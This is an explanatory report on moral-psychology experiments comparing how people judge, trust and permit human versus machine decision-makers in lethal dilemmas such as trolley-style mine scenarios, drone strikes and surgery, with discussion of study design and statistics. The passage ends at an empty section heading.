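# Do people judge machine and human decision-makers by different moral standards in lethal choices?

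## What is compared and how it is measured

Since 2015, some moral psychologists have studied how ordinary people's judgements of right and wrong change when a machine makes the decision instead of a human, mostly in cases where someone will die. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) reported the first such comparison, between a human and a robot, in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* Later researchers have replaced the robot with drones, computer programs and self-driving cars. This report calls all of these "machine agents", without claiming that they have minds or can really be held responsible for anything. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) use "agent" in the same practical sense in their review of the field, *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*.

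In one experiment in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle gave some participants a story about a repairman at a rail switch in a coal mine, and gave others the same story with a "state-of-the-art repair robot" at the switch. In the first version, the repairman is inspecting the rails when he sees a train carrying four miners that has lost its brakes and steering. If it stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. He can send it down a side rail, where it will kill a single miner who is wearing a headset against the noise of his power tool. Hitting that miner will slow the train and save the four, and the repairman throws the switch.

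The robot and the man have the same options, and the deaths are the same. A human-machine asymmetry is a difference in how people judge a human and a machine that do the same thing in the same situation. The difference can take several forms. Someone might think that no robot should make such a decision at all. Someone else might expect the robot to throw the switch but think the man may throw it or not, or might think both did wrong but blame only the man. An experiment that detects one of these reactions can miss the others.

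### Five measures

Permission to decide is a judgement about whether this agent should be the one making the decision, whatever it chooses. It can differ from any view about the choice itself. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, one experiment set the life of one pedestrian against the lives of two. Participants preferred the choice that saved two, whether a human or an AI made it, and across the study they still rated the AI as the less permissible decision-maker. (The word "permissible" causes trouble here, since most researchers apply it to the act.)

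A norm judgement is about which option the agent may or ought to take, and it is made before anyone knows the agent's choice. In *Moral Judgments*, a review that classifies the field's measures, Malle (2021) notes that people tend to treat an act as either forbidden or not, with no degrees in between. He also warns that question wordings are not interchangeable. Survey respondents do not treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent, although the two are logically the same.

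After the agent has acted, researchers can ask for a wrongness judgement, a yes-or-no answer to whether the agent's choice was morally wrong. People judge almost only intentional acts to be wrong, and they consider the agent's reasons for acting. In Malle's example, it is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

A blame judgement is a graded rating, often from 0 to 100, of how much blame the agent deserves. It draws on more information than the wrongness verdict does. People blame one another for accidents, and in doing so they consider whether the agent could have prevented the harm, whether it had a duty to, and how things turned out. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments in which the same reckless act drew more blame when it happened to do more damage, while verdicts of wrongness depended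 mainly on what the agent believed and wanted. Blame ratings for humans and machines can therefore differ for more reasons than wrongness verdicts can. For example, two people may agree that the robot did wrong but disagree about what a robot could have foreseen.

Trust concerns whether people would rely on the agent's next decision. People can approve of the agent's last decision without trusting it to make the next one. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study whose participants thought it was right to kill one person to save others, but still thought badly of the character of someone who wanted to do it.

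There is some dispute about how far the measures differ. The philosopher Williston, whom Scheutz and Malle cite, argued that an agent in a moral dilemma may act wrongly and yet not deserve blame. In the mine dilemma, if both of the repairman's options are wrong, he cannot avoid doing wrong, and blaming him for it seems harsh. People's judgements of permissibility and wrongness can also differ. Malle reports a dilemma in which 65% of participants, asked beforehand, called throwing the switch permissible, which should leave about 35% who would call it wrong. But among other participants, who learned that the protagonist had thrown the switch, 49% called it wrong.

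Malle cites two studies, by O'Hara and colleagues and by Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, in which people gave nearly the same ratings whether they were asked about wrongness, blame or permissibility. He suggests that participants may have treated the questions as one because both teams asked about acts already done and used rating scales throughout. That is plausible, though he grants that nobody has run the full comparison. But it cannot be the full explanation, because the experiments in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) had both features, and the first still found a difference between the agents in blame alone. In that experiment, 195 students gave an AI program an average of 44 points of blame out of 100 and a railway worker 32, with no reliable difference in wrongness or permissibility, so asking only about wrongness would have shown no asymmetry.

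### The vignette experiment

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which people read and judge a randomly assigned version of a short story, and the versions differ in one detail. Random assignment makes people who dislike robots or have strong views about killing about equally likely to get either version, so a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the detail that changed.

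In a between-subjects comparison, each participant judges one agent and the researchers compare groups; in a within-subject comparison, each participant judges both agents. Scheutz and Malle made both comparisons with 199 adults recruited online. Each participant first judged a human or a robot that either threw the switch or left it alone, and then judged the other agent in the same position. When the robot came first, 33% said it was wrong for the robot to throw the switch, compared with 24% when it came after the human. The order had a larger effect on judgments of human inaction, which 14% called wrong when the human came first and 35% when the human came after a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that the first agent sets a standard for judging the second.

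A between-subjects comparison is the cleaner test because it shows how people respond to a robot when nobody has prompted them to think about a human. But someone deciding whether a machine should replace a person considers both, so a within-subjects comparison is closer to that decision.

Other details of the story can matter as much as the agent. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both erred, but blamed automated drivers more in a different set of situations. Vignettes are also clearer than real wrongdoing, which Kupfer and colleagues point out is often ambiguous, especially about what the agent had in mind. The reader of the mine story, by contrast, knows for certain who will die on each track.

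### The trolley problem

The mine story is a version of the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the Switch form, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge form, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Both actions kill one person and save five, but many people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the man.

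One explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that causing a grave harm can be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even where causing the same harm as a means to that good would be impermissible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doctrine of Double Effect*). Switch is a side-effect dilemma because the one death is foreseen but does not save anybody, and the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Footbridge is a means-end dilemma because the one person's body saves the others.

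Footbridge also differs from Switch in that the agent has to use physical force on the victim. Loop helps to separate these two differences. As in Switch, the bystander only diverts the trolley, but the body of the person on the other track stops it. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the order is more reliable than the percentages. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, ran experiments in 45 countries and found that physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable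 in each of the three cultural regions they compared.

Scheutz and Malle's mine story has the same structure as Loop. The train slows because it hits the single miner, but nobody touches him. Awad and colleagues note that many people cannot easily say whether the death in Loop is intended or merely foreseen, and the mine story has the same problem. When a researcher writes a means-end dilemma, some participants may read the death as a side effect.

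Psychologists usually call the choice to sacrifice one person to save several "utilitarian", after the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. They call the refusal "deontological", after the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The labels apply only to the answers, and Bago and colleagues stress that a person can give the utilitarian answer for non-utilitarian reasons. The same caution applies to a robot that throws the switch, since the story does not describe how the robot reasoned.

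### A difference of differences

If participants blame a robot more than a man, they may hold the two to different standards about what to do at the switch. Or they may dislike the robot being there and blame it more whatever it does. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs four groups, one for each combination of agent and choice. The figures below are average blame ratings from two imaginary studies.

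| | Throws the switch | Leaves it alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, human | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Study A, machine | 65 | 45 | +20 |
| Study B, human | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Study B, machine | 35 | 45 | −10 |

In Study A, the machine gets 15 more points of blame than the human for either choice. Acting adds 20 points for each agent, so the difference of the differences is 20 − 20 = 0. People are harsher on the machine, but there is no sign that they wanted it to choose differently from the human. In Study B, each agent averages 40 points, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But the difference of the differences is 20 − (−10) = 30, because people blame the human more for acting and the machine more for holding back. Statisticians call this an interaction. Malle and Scheutz describe a crossed asymmetry like the one in Study B in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* The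 2023 experiment with the railway worker was closer to Study A, with more blame for the AI and no interaction.

Interactions are harder to detect than simple gaps because the chance error in all four averages adds up. With 50 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points (roughly, how far a typical answer lies from its group's average), the margin of error is about 10 points for the gap between two groups and about 14 for the difference of differences. A study of this size would very probably detect the 30-point interaction in Study B but could easily miss one of 10 points. Experiments with around 200 participants are common in this field, so finding no interaction in one of them is fairly weak evidence that people treat the two agents alike.

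Researchers often report the size of a gap as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, a d of 0.2 is a gap of 5 points on the blame scale and a d of 1.2 is a gap of 30. If the answers follow bell curves, a random person from the group with the higher average gives a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 80% of the time when d is 1.2. The 12-point blame gap in the 2023 experiment is a d of a little under 0.5.

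### Minds and final authority

Many of these studies also measure mind perception, which is how much people believe something can think and feel. Differences in mind perception may be one reason people judge humans and machines differently. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had website visitors compare thirteen characters, two at a time, on capacities such as feeling pain or planning. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. The eighteen capacities fell into two groups, which the researchers named "experience" (such as hunger, fear, pain and joy) and "agency" (self-control, memory, planning and thought). God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

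The two dimensions correlated with different moral attitudes. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. How painful it would be to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with its experience and 0.26 with its agency. These correlations rest on only thirteen characters. Researchers still debate the number of dimensions, though *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023), with 181 participants, again supported two.

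Final authority is the power to make or veto the decision that takes effect, rather than only advise on it. US weapons policy names three relations a human can have to a machine's decision. A "human in the loop" weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2020), so the human decides. With a human "on the loop", operators can monitor the weapon and halt it (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2024), so they have a veto. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it, a definition that the Congressional Research Service (2026) still quoted in April. Someone who watches such a weapon on a screen and cannot stop it has no final authority. A veto can also give an operator little control if they have only two seconds to use it.

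The story about the repair robot in the mine includes no foreman who could confirm or cancel the robot's decision, so participants are judging a machine with final authority. They might answer differently about a robot that only recommends throwing the switch.

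## Whether people want a machine to decide, and whom they trust

In the first experiments on robots and runaway trains, researchers assumed that the robot would make the decision and asked what it should do. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) asked whether people want a machine to make such decisions at all. They recruited participants in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace. In most of their nine studies, each participant read about either a human or a machine and then rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decider to make these decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden from making these decisions". Bigman and Gray reversed the last rating and averaged the three. They call this average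 "permissibility", but it measures how strongly participants agree that the decider should be allowed to make these decisions.

### Driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes

In the driving study, participants read that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or an autonomous computer program would make them. Ratings averaged 4.33 for the driver and 2.80 for the program, a very large gap (d = 1.60). The story described no dilemma or accident, so participants' objection to the program did not depend on anything it had done.

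The parole study compared a state committee with a supercomputer called CompNet. In the surgery studies, a boy has a spinal injury that will probably leave him paralysed. An operation could repair it but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate. In the military studies, a US drone over Baghdad detects a man in a crowded suburb who looks like a known terrorist, and either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile. The table gives the average ratings.

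| Decision | Outcome in the story | Machine | Human | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | None given | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None given | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Surgery | Jason dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike | Four children die, the terrorist survives | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |
| Drone strike, reworded | The same | 1.65 | 2.77 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike | Half read a bad outcome, half a good one | 1.90 | 3.53 | about 1.5 |
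| Surgery | Jason recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.62 |

The first versions of the surgery and drone stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the human as full of it, which could have produced the gap by itself. The rewording in the fifth row removed those descriptions, and the gap in the drone story shrank only slightly.

Even the humans scored just under the midpoint of 3, with Dr Jones at 2.81 after the boy's death and Colonel Jones at 2.97 after the failed strike. Participants seem to have been uneasy about anyone making these decisions, and more uneasy about a machine.

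People may rate machines lower because they expect them to decide badly. Bigman and Gray tried to rule this out by varying how the story ended. In the drone study with two outcomes, the missile either killed the four children or killed the terrorist and left a few bystanders with minor injuries. The good outcome raised the average rating from 2.37 to 3.08, which is a little odd for a question about who should decide, since neither decider could have known the outcome in advance. But ratings rose for both the human and the machine, and the gap between them did not reliably change. HealthComp also scored lower than Dr Jones when Jason recovered.

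Expectations may still play a part. The statements are about "these decisions" in general, and someone can accept that the machine got one operation right and still expect it to get the next one wrong. Telling participants the success rates is a better test, and Bigman and Gray did this in their last study. Among participants who rated one decider each, HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr Jones 2.94. That gap of 0.45 points is smaller than the gaps of 0.90 and 0.72 in the earlier surgery studies. The studies differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but worries about performance may account for some of the aversion, though not all of it.

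### Does a missing mind explain the aversion?

Bigman and Gray think people object to machines partly because machines seem to lack a full mind. Their participants also rated the decision-maker's agency (thinking and planning) and experience (feeling). In the parole study, the committee scored 3.88 for agency and CompNet scored 2.73. For experience, the committee scored 3.70 and CompNet scored 1.20, where the lowest possible score was 1.

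They then ran a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in permission between machine and human could be explained by mind perception. This estimate multiplies the difference in mind ratings between machine and human by the strength of the link between mind ratings and permission, holding the type of decider constant. In the parole study, the whole gap was 1.6 points, of which about 0.8 was associated with agency and 0.2 with experience, leaving 0.6 unexplained. The split varied a good deal between stories. For the failed drone strike, experience accounted for about 0.9 of the 1.3 points and agency for 0.2, while for the successful operation only agency made a reliable contribution.

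A mediation analysis cannot show that the perceived lack of mind causes the aversion. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to read about a human or a machine, but they could not assign participants' opinions of its mind. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may give it lower ratings for both its right to decide and its intelligence because of that dislike. The drone study with two outcomes shows some sign of this, since participants credited the decider with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it failed (2.56), although the decider was the same. Nearly everyone in that study also rated CompNet's capacity for experience at or near the bottom of the scale (mean 1.10, standard deviation 0.22), so "it has no feelings" and "it is a machine" were almost the same variable, and no regression can separate them well.

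A better test is to vary how much mind a decision-maker is described as having and see whether people's willingness to let him decide changes. Bigman and Gray did this with 485 participants and a human decision-maker, Colonel Jones. Participants rated it more permissible for him to decide when he was described as high rather than low in agency (3.27 versus 2.71) or in experience (3.24 versus 2.76). So perceived mind affects whom people would permit to decide, at least among humans.

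The same approach failed with the machine. Some participants heard HealthComp speak in a flat voice and say it had no emotions, while others heard an expressive voice that claimed to have them. Permission ratings averaged 2.29 for the flat voice and 2.43 for the expressive one, a difference that chance could easily explain. But this was a weak test, because participants hardly believed HealthComp had emotions (the rating for experience rose only from 1.14 to 1.95). Bigman and Gray also suspect that a computer with feelings unnerves people, which could have cancelled any benefit.

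Some objections to machine decision-makers have little to do with whether the machine has a mind. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025), 16 participants (19%) raised the problem of how a robot would handle morality. One asked who could say that the programmer's moral opinions were right. Another thought that those who cannot be held accountable for a decision should not make it. Making a machine more capable or more emotional would not remove that objection.

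### A doctor who takes the machine's advice

Bigman and Gray gave another 100 people three options for who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. So 96 gave the doctor final authority, but two-thirds of them wanted to involve the machine.

With a sample of this size, the true share who would let HealthComp decide is probably between 1% and 10%, so the main result is fairly reliable. The figure of 64 needs more care, because participants had no reason to think that the advice would delay the operation or that Dr Jones might follow it without thinking, and they knew nothing about how accurate either he or HealthComp was. Perhaps more surprisingly, 32 people turned the advice down. Bigman and Gray take this as a sign of how stubborn the aversion is, though some of the 32 may have thought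 that a doctor does not need a computer.

The options also left out an arrangement common in real systems, in which the machine decides but a human can overrule it. Some of the 64 might have been content with that, but the results don't show how many.

### When the machine is more accurate

The last of the nine studies had two parts. In the first, 201 people had to choose between Dr Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% chose HealthComp. The share was 72% when HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%.

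In the second part, each participant rated either Dr Jones or HealthComp, again from 1 to 5. Participants learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and that the one they were rating succeeded either 75% or 95% of the time. The higher rate made no reliable difference to the ratings. Dr Jones with a 75% success rate scored slightly higher (2.94) than HealthComp with a 95% rate (2.63), although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

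Psychologists have found such reversals elsewhere. People may prefer one option when they see two side by side and the other when they judge each alone, often because a number means little without something to compare it with. That can't be the whole explanation here, since participants who rated one decider had the 75% figure for comparison. More likely, they took the statements to be about what sort of thing should make the decision and thought the success rate had little to do with that. The ratings of the doctor support this reading. An expert Dr Jones did not score clearly higher than an average one, though he should have if participants had discounted only the machine's record.

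The two parts also differed in that people who had to choose could not reject both deciders. Someone who thought neither should decide alone could still pick the one that fails less often, so the 72% may include people who would have given HealthComp a low rating. Likewise, someone who gave the machine a low rating might still accept it if the alternative were worse. It would have been useful to offer the doctor advised by the machine here as well, because a doctor who always followed HealthComp's advice would share its 95% success rate and keep the final say.

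A survey on whether the public would accept a machine with final authority will tend to find opposition if it asks only about the machine, but a hospital that publishes both the doctor's and the machine's success rates might find that most people want the machine. Neither result can be assumed to show people's real attitude. The side-by-side comparison makes it hard to overlook that choosing the doctor means 25 failures in every 100 operations instead of 5, which surely ought to count. But it also draws attention to the one respect in which the machine is better, and away from whatever people objected to when they considered it alone. Even when shown both rates, 28% chose the doctor.

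### Newer samples

Bigman and Gray's participants answered years before chatbots became common, so their views might be out of date. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, gave 771 people in the United Kingdom nearly the same three statements, this time about who should manage hospital waiting lists. Human staff averaged 3.95 and a computer program 2.93, so the aversion appeared in another country and with a less dramatic decision. The study only partly addresses the concern about dates, because the project's ethics approval seems to date from 2021 and participants may have replied before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

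Rolison and colleagues also found that people thought the program was better than staff at avoiding errors and bias, but less able to communicate and think flexibly, and far less able to feel. People who attributed more agency to the decision-maker were more willing to permit it to decide. Perceived emotional experience made no reliable difference, which conflicts with Bigman and Gray's finding for the drone strike. Perhaps people care less about a decision-maker's feelings when the decision concerns a physiotherapy waiting list than when it concerns a drone strike.

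In a further study, 300 people each rated 40 referral centres, which were either all run by human staff or all run by computer programs. Each centre had between one and five stars for avoiding errors, for avoiding bias, for intelligence and communication, and for emotional experience. An extra star for avoiding errors raised a centre's rating by about 0.40 points, and an extra star for emotional experience raised it by 0.14. A program with four stars for avoiding errors and three for everything else scored 3.00, slightly above human staff with three stars throughout (2.90). A program with five stars for emotional experience and three for everything else still scored below those human staff.

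Participants in that study gave performance a lot of weight, even though none of them compared a human with a machine. This is probably because they saw dozens of centres with different scores, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants saw a single decider with a single success rate. People may take accuracy into account when they can compare options, even if the options aren't a human and a machine.

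More recent findings are similar. Participants in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* rated an AI as a less permissible decision-maker than a human driver, and reported more anger and fear and less sympathy towards it. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) notes that people generally see moderate agency and minimal experience in today's chatbots, much as earlier participants saw CompNet. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) adds some behavioural evidence. It reviews laboratory experiments with money at stake, including one in which Gogoll and Uhl found a strong aversion to handing an algorithm tasks that affect someone else. None of these studies followed the same people as they got used to AI, so they cannot show whether familiarity weakens the aversion.

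### Trust in a moral adviser

Most people in the three-way choice wanted the machine's advice, but that advice was about a medical risk. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) studied moral advice in four experiments with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,008 participants read two dilemmas, said what they thought was right, and then read an adviser's recommendation. Half had human advisers with expert training and half had AI advisers. One dilemma was means-end, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. The other was a side-effect dilemma, such as whether to divert poisonous gas away from six patients and into a room holding one person. The adviser either recommended the sacrifice for the greater good or rejected it because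 killing is wrong.

Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI advisers in future, and said they would blame a person more for following an AI's advice than a human's. The effects were reliable but not large, and trust in the AI advisers still tended to be above the midpoint of the scale.

Trust also depended on what the adviser recommended. Participants had less trust in advisers who recommended the sacrifice in the means-end dilemmas, but more trust in those who recommended it in the side-effect dilemmas. This is largely because participants trusted advisers they agreed with, since 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42% did in the means-end ones. When Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants put somewhat more trust in advisers who rejected the sacrifice, in both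 kinds of dilemma.

People expect AI to be utilitarian, but that may not be why they distrust it. Participants in the second experiment were more surprised when an AI rejected the utilitarian option than when a human did. In the fourth, when asked which of four advisers was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended the sacrifice. A participant quoted in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) thought the AI might have been instructed to save as many people as possible.

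But Myers and Everett rarely found a difference in trust between human and AI advisers who recommended the sacrifice, so the utilitarian advice itself cannot be what participants held against the AI advisers. In the second experiment, after they adjusted for agreement, recommending a killing lowered trust in human advisers more than in AI advisers. People seem to have given an AI less credit than a human for refusing to kill. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI might therefore be useful for raising options that a human adviser would be reluctant to mention.

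Participants also said whether they expected to agree with the adviser about a different moral problem. Agreeing with a human adviser made people expect to agree again, but agreeing with an AI did not, as though they put its good advice down to luck. This may help explain why HealthComp's successful operation did so little to win people over.

Participants did not want an adviser to be too flexible, either. In the fourth experiment, one adviser always refused to endorse killing one employee to save others. Another refused when the killing would save five people but agreed when it would save 1,000. Participants agreed with the two about equally, but put more trust in the one that never changed its answer. They least trusted an adviser that changed its answer when the story was about a woman instead of a man.

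### Trusting performance and trusting morals

Myers and Everett measured trust with a single question about how trustworthy the adviser was, but people can mean different things by "trustworthy". *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes a distinction by Malle and his colleague Daniel Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust. The words fell into four groups. Two of them, reliable and capable, make up performance trust, and the other two, sincere and ethical, make up moral trust. People tend to think mainly of performance trust when they judge machines, and of both kinds when they judge each other.

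Wood's example is an AI that selects targets in war. It may find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them very reliably, but without any check for nearby civilians. Another system may strike less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk. The first deserves more performance trust and the second more moral trust, and Wood thinks it is a mistake to rank them on a single scale. Trust also depends on what people need from the system. A regular army unit might trust a highly lethal drone that peacekeepers would not want near them.

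The distinction between performance trust and moral trust makes the earlier results easier to reconcile. A 95% success rate is a reason for performance trust, and it was enough for most people who had to choose between HealthComp and Dr Jones. Advice about smothering a baby has no success rate, because people disagree about what would count as success. An adviser in that case has to rely on moral trust, and people placed less of it in the AI advisers.

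People do not always rate machines below humans on moral matters, however. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies about upholding moral rules that others have already settled, such as a company's ban on forced labour among its suppliers. People rated AI more favourably than humans in this role, apparently because they did not suspect it of ulterior motives, which is close to what Malle and Ullman call sincerity. The studies used business settings, so it is unclear whether the result would hold for a machine that enforced a rule about whom to kill. But it suggests that people object more to machines using their own discretion in moral matters than to machines being involved at all.

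### Trust and influence

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the opposite of Myers and Everett. Participants had a chance to win £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated ChatGPT considerably more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), and also more rational and more convincing.

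These findings may disagree for several reasons. Maier and colleagues' human advisers were strangers recruited online, who wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with ChatGPT's 525, whereas Myers and Everett had described human experts with extensive training. ChatGPT was also more agreeable, endorsing what the other person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. And participants weren't directly deciding whether anyone lived or died. The experiment shows that people can trust an AI more than a person in a conversation about a moral choice, but it gives little reason to expect the same in the crying baby case.

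The greater trust in ChatGPT did not change how much people donated. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. When ChatGPT and the human advisers suggested an amount, it was about £36 in both cases, so even participants who trusted ChatGPT more had little reason to act differently.

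Advice can also influence people who place no special trust in its source. Myers and Everett describe an experiment by Krügel and colleagues in which advice for or against pushing the man in Footbridge changed how acceptable people found pushing him. The effect was the same whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a human adviser. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that such advice sways people even when it comes without reasons. So people who keep the final decision and say they do not much trust the machine may still decide as it recommends.

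*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) tested whether a machine's rank affects how readily people follow its advice. In a computer game, 31 people guided aircraft past enemy fire while an artificial teammate recommended routes. The teammate's badge showed it as the player's subordinate, equal or superior, and its error rate was the same at every rank. Gall and Stanton expected players to follow a human-looking superior most often, as soldiers are supposed to, but players were more likely to accept recommendations from teammates of lower rank. With so few players this is weak evidence, but it fits the choice most people made about Jason's operation, where they welcomed the machine's advice as long as the doctor was in charge.

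## Killing one to save four: what is permitted and what is blamed

People who would rather not have a robot at the rail switch can still have a view about what it should do. In 2015, Malle and colleagues asked for such views in two online experiments with 316 people. They used the first version of the mine dilemma, which they meant as a side-effect dilemma, unlike the later version, in which hitting the single miner slows the train.

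In the first experiment, participants said whether it was permissible to throw the switch. Scheutz and Malle report that 71% said yes overall and 65% said yes for the repairman. If the two groups were of similar size, about 77% said yes for the robot. This 12-point gap is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's subtitle, "People Apply Different Moral Norms to Human and Robot Agents". If about half of the 316 people took part in this experiment, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

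In the second experiment, participants learned what the repairman or robot had decided and said whether the decision was morally wrong. The table shows their answers and the average blame ratings from the 2015 paper.

| | Human throws the switch | Human leaves it alone | Robot throws the switch | Robot leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the choice wrong | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Average blame (0 to 100) | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |

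About half the participants thought the repairman did wrong by throwing the switch, but only about one in eight thought so of the robot, a gap of 36 points. For leaving the switch alone, the gap was 15 points in the other direction, with more participants thinking the robot did wrong. The combined difference of 51 points is very unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is stronger for the first gap than for the second. With about 40 people in each group, the margin of error on a gap between two groups is roughly 20 points, which the 36-point gap well exceeds and the 15-point gap does not. Oddly, later studies have mostly not confirmed the larger gap but have confirmed the harsher judgement of the robot's inaction, though in blame ratings.

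In the 2015 blame ratings, the repairman got 20 points more than the robot for throwing the switch, and the robot got 17 points more than the repairman for leaving it alone. Averaged over both choices, their ratings were almost equal, at 36 for the repairman and 34.5 for the robot. The robot still got more blame for throwing the switch than for leaving it alone. A year later, Malle and Scheutz reported three more studies, which also varied the robot's appearance, and described the asymmetry as people blaming robots more for inaction than for action. That description fits the 2015 wrongness verdicts but not the blame ratings.

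The difference between the human and the machine in the share of people who objected to throwing the switch also grew, from about 12 points before people knew the decision to 36 after. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded differently and answered by different people. Still, most of the asymmetry seems to have come from how people judged a finished act, and much less from what they thought the agent was allowed to do.

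### When the one death saves the others

Scheutz and Malle used a version of the story with 199 participants to test whether the asymmetry would hold for a more instrumental killing. They found no reliable difference between the agents. Overall, 36% of participants called it wrong to throw the switch and 16% called it wrong to leave it alone. Average blame was 41.6 for throwing it and 21.5 for leaving it. If only the first agent each person judged is counted, 39% condemned the repairman for acting and 14% for not acting, compared with 33% and 18% for the robot.

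The difference of the differences is now 10 points instead of 51, but a study of this size has a margin of error of about 24 points. The true value could be zero, or it could be 30, which would be a substantial asymmetry, so the result doesn't show that the asymmetry disappeared. The remaining differences were in the same direction as in 2015, with slightly more tolerance for the robot's action and slightly less for its inaction. The drop from 51 to 10 is probably real, though comparing two separate samples can't confirm it.

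Judgements of the robot changed most. The share who condemned it for throwing the switch rose from 13% to 33%, while the share who condemned the repairman fell from 49% to 39%. One reading is that people will let a robot redirect a danger but object when anyone, human or machine, uses a person's body to stop a train. The doctrine of double effect would then matter more for robots than for humans in this dilemma.

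Scheutz and Malle had two other explanations. The first is that the 2015 story didn't make clear why the four miners survived on the side rail. Participants may have assumed that the repairman was using the single miner to slow the train, but that for the robot the death was only a side effect. The 2015 asymmetry would then partly reflect different readings of the story. The second is that the new version mentioned saving more often, with the phrases "can be saved" and "would survive". This wording could have changed the judgements by making people more favourable to the sacrifice, regardless of the means-end structure. The experiment changed the wording and the means-end structure together, so it can't separate their effects.

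Participants may also not have felt the means-end structure strongly. Scheutz and Malle expected it to draw more condemnation, but the share who called throwing the switch wrong was only slightly higher than in 2015 (36% against about 30%), and blame was no higher. These results are less surprising given Awad and colleagues' data from 42 countries, in which acceptance of the sacrifice was only 9 points lower in Loop than in Switch.

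Other studies of means-end dilemmas have had mixed results. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reports a Footbridge experiment in which judgements depended on what the agent did and not on whether it was an AI or a human, which agrees with Scheutz and Malle. Chu and Liu (2023), however, found that people were more accepting of some decisions in this kind of case when a robot made them. Hristova and Grinberg, in *Should Robots Kill?*, compared a human, a humanoid robot and an automated system in both kinds of dilemma. Several of their findings seem to agree with those of 2015, but their sample was small. At most, the asymmetry seems less dependable in means-end dilemmas, rather than always absent.

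The difference between judgments of the robot and the human also partly reappeared in Scheutz and Malle's own experiment, among participants who judged the repairman first and the robot second. Of these participants, 24% said the robot was wrong to throw the switch and 39% said the repairman was, although they had read the same means-end story about both.

### Similar norms, different blame

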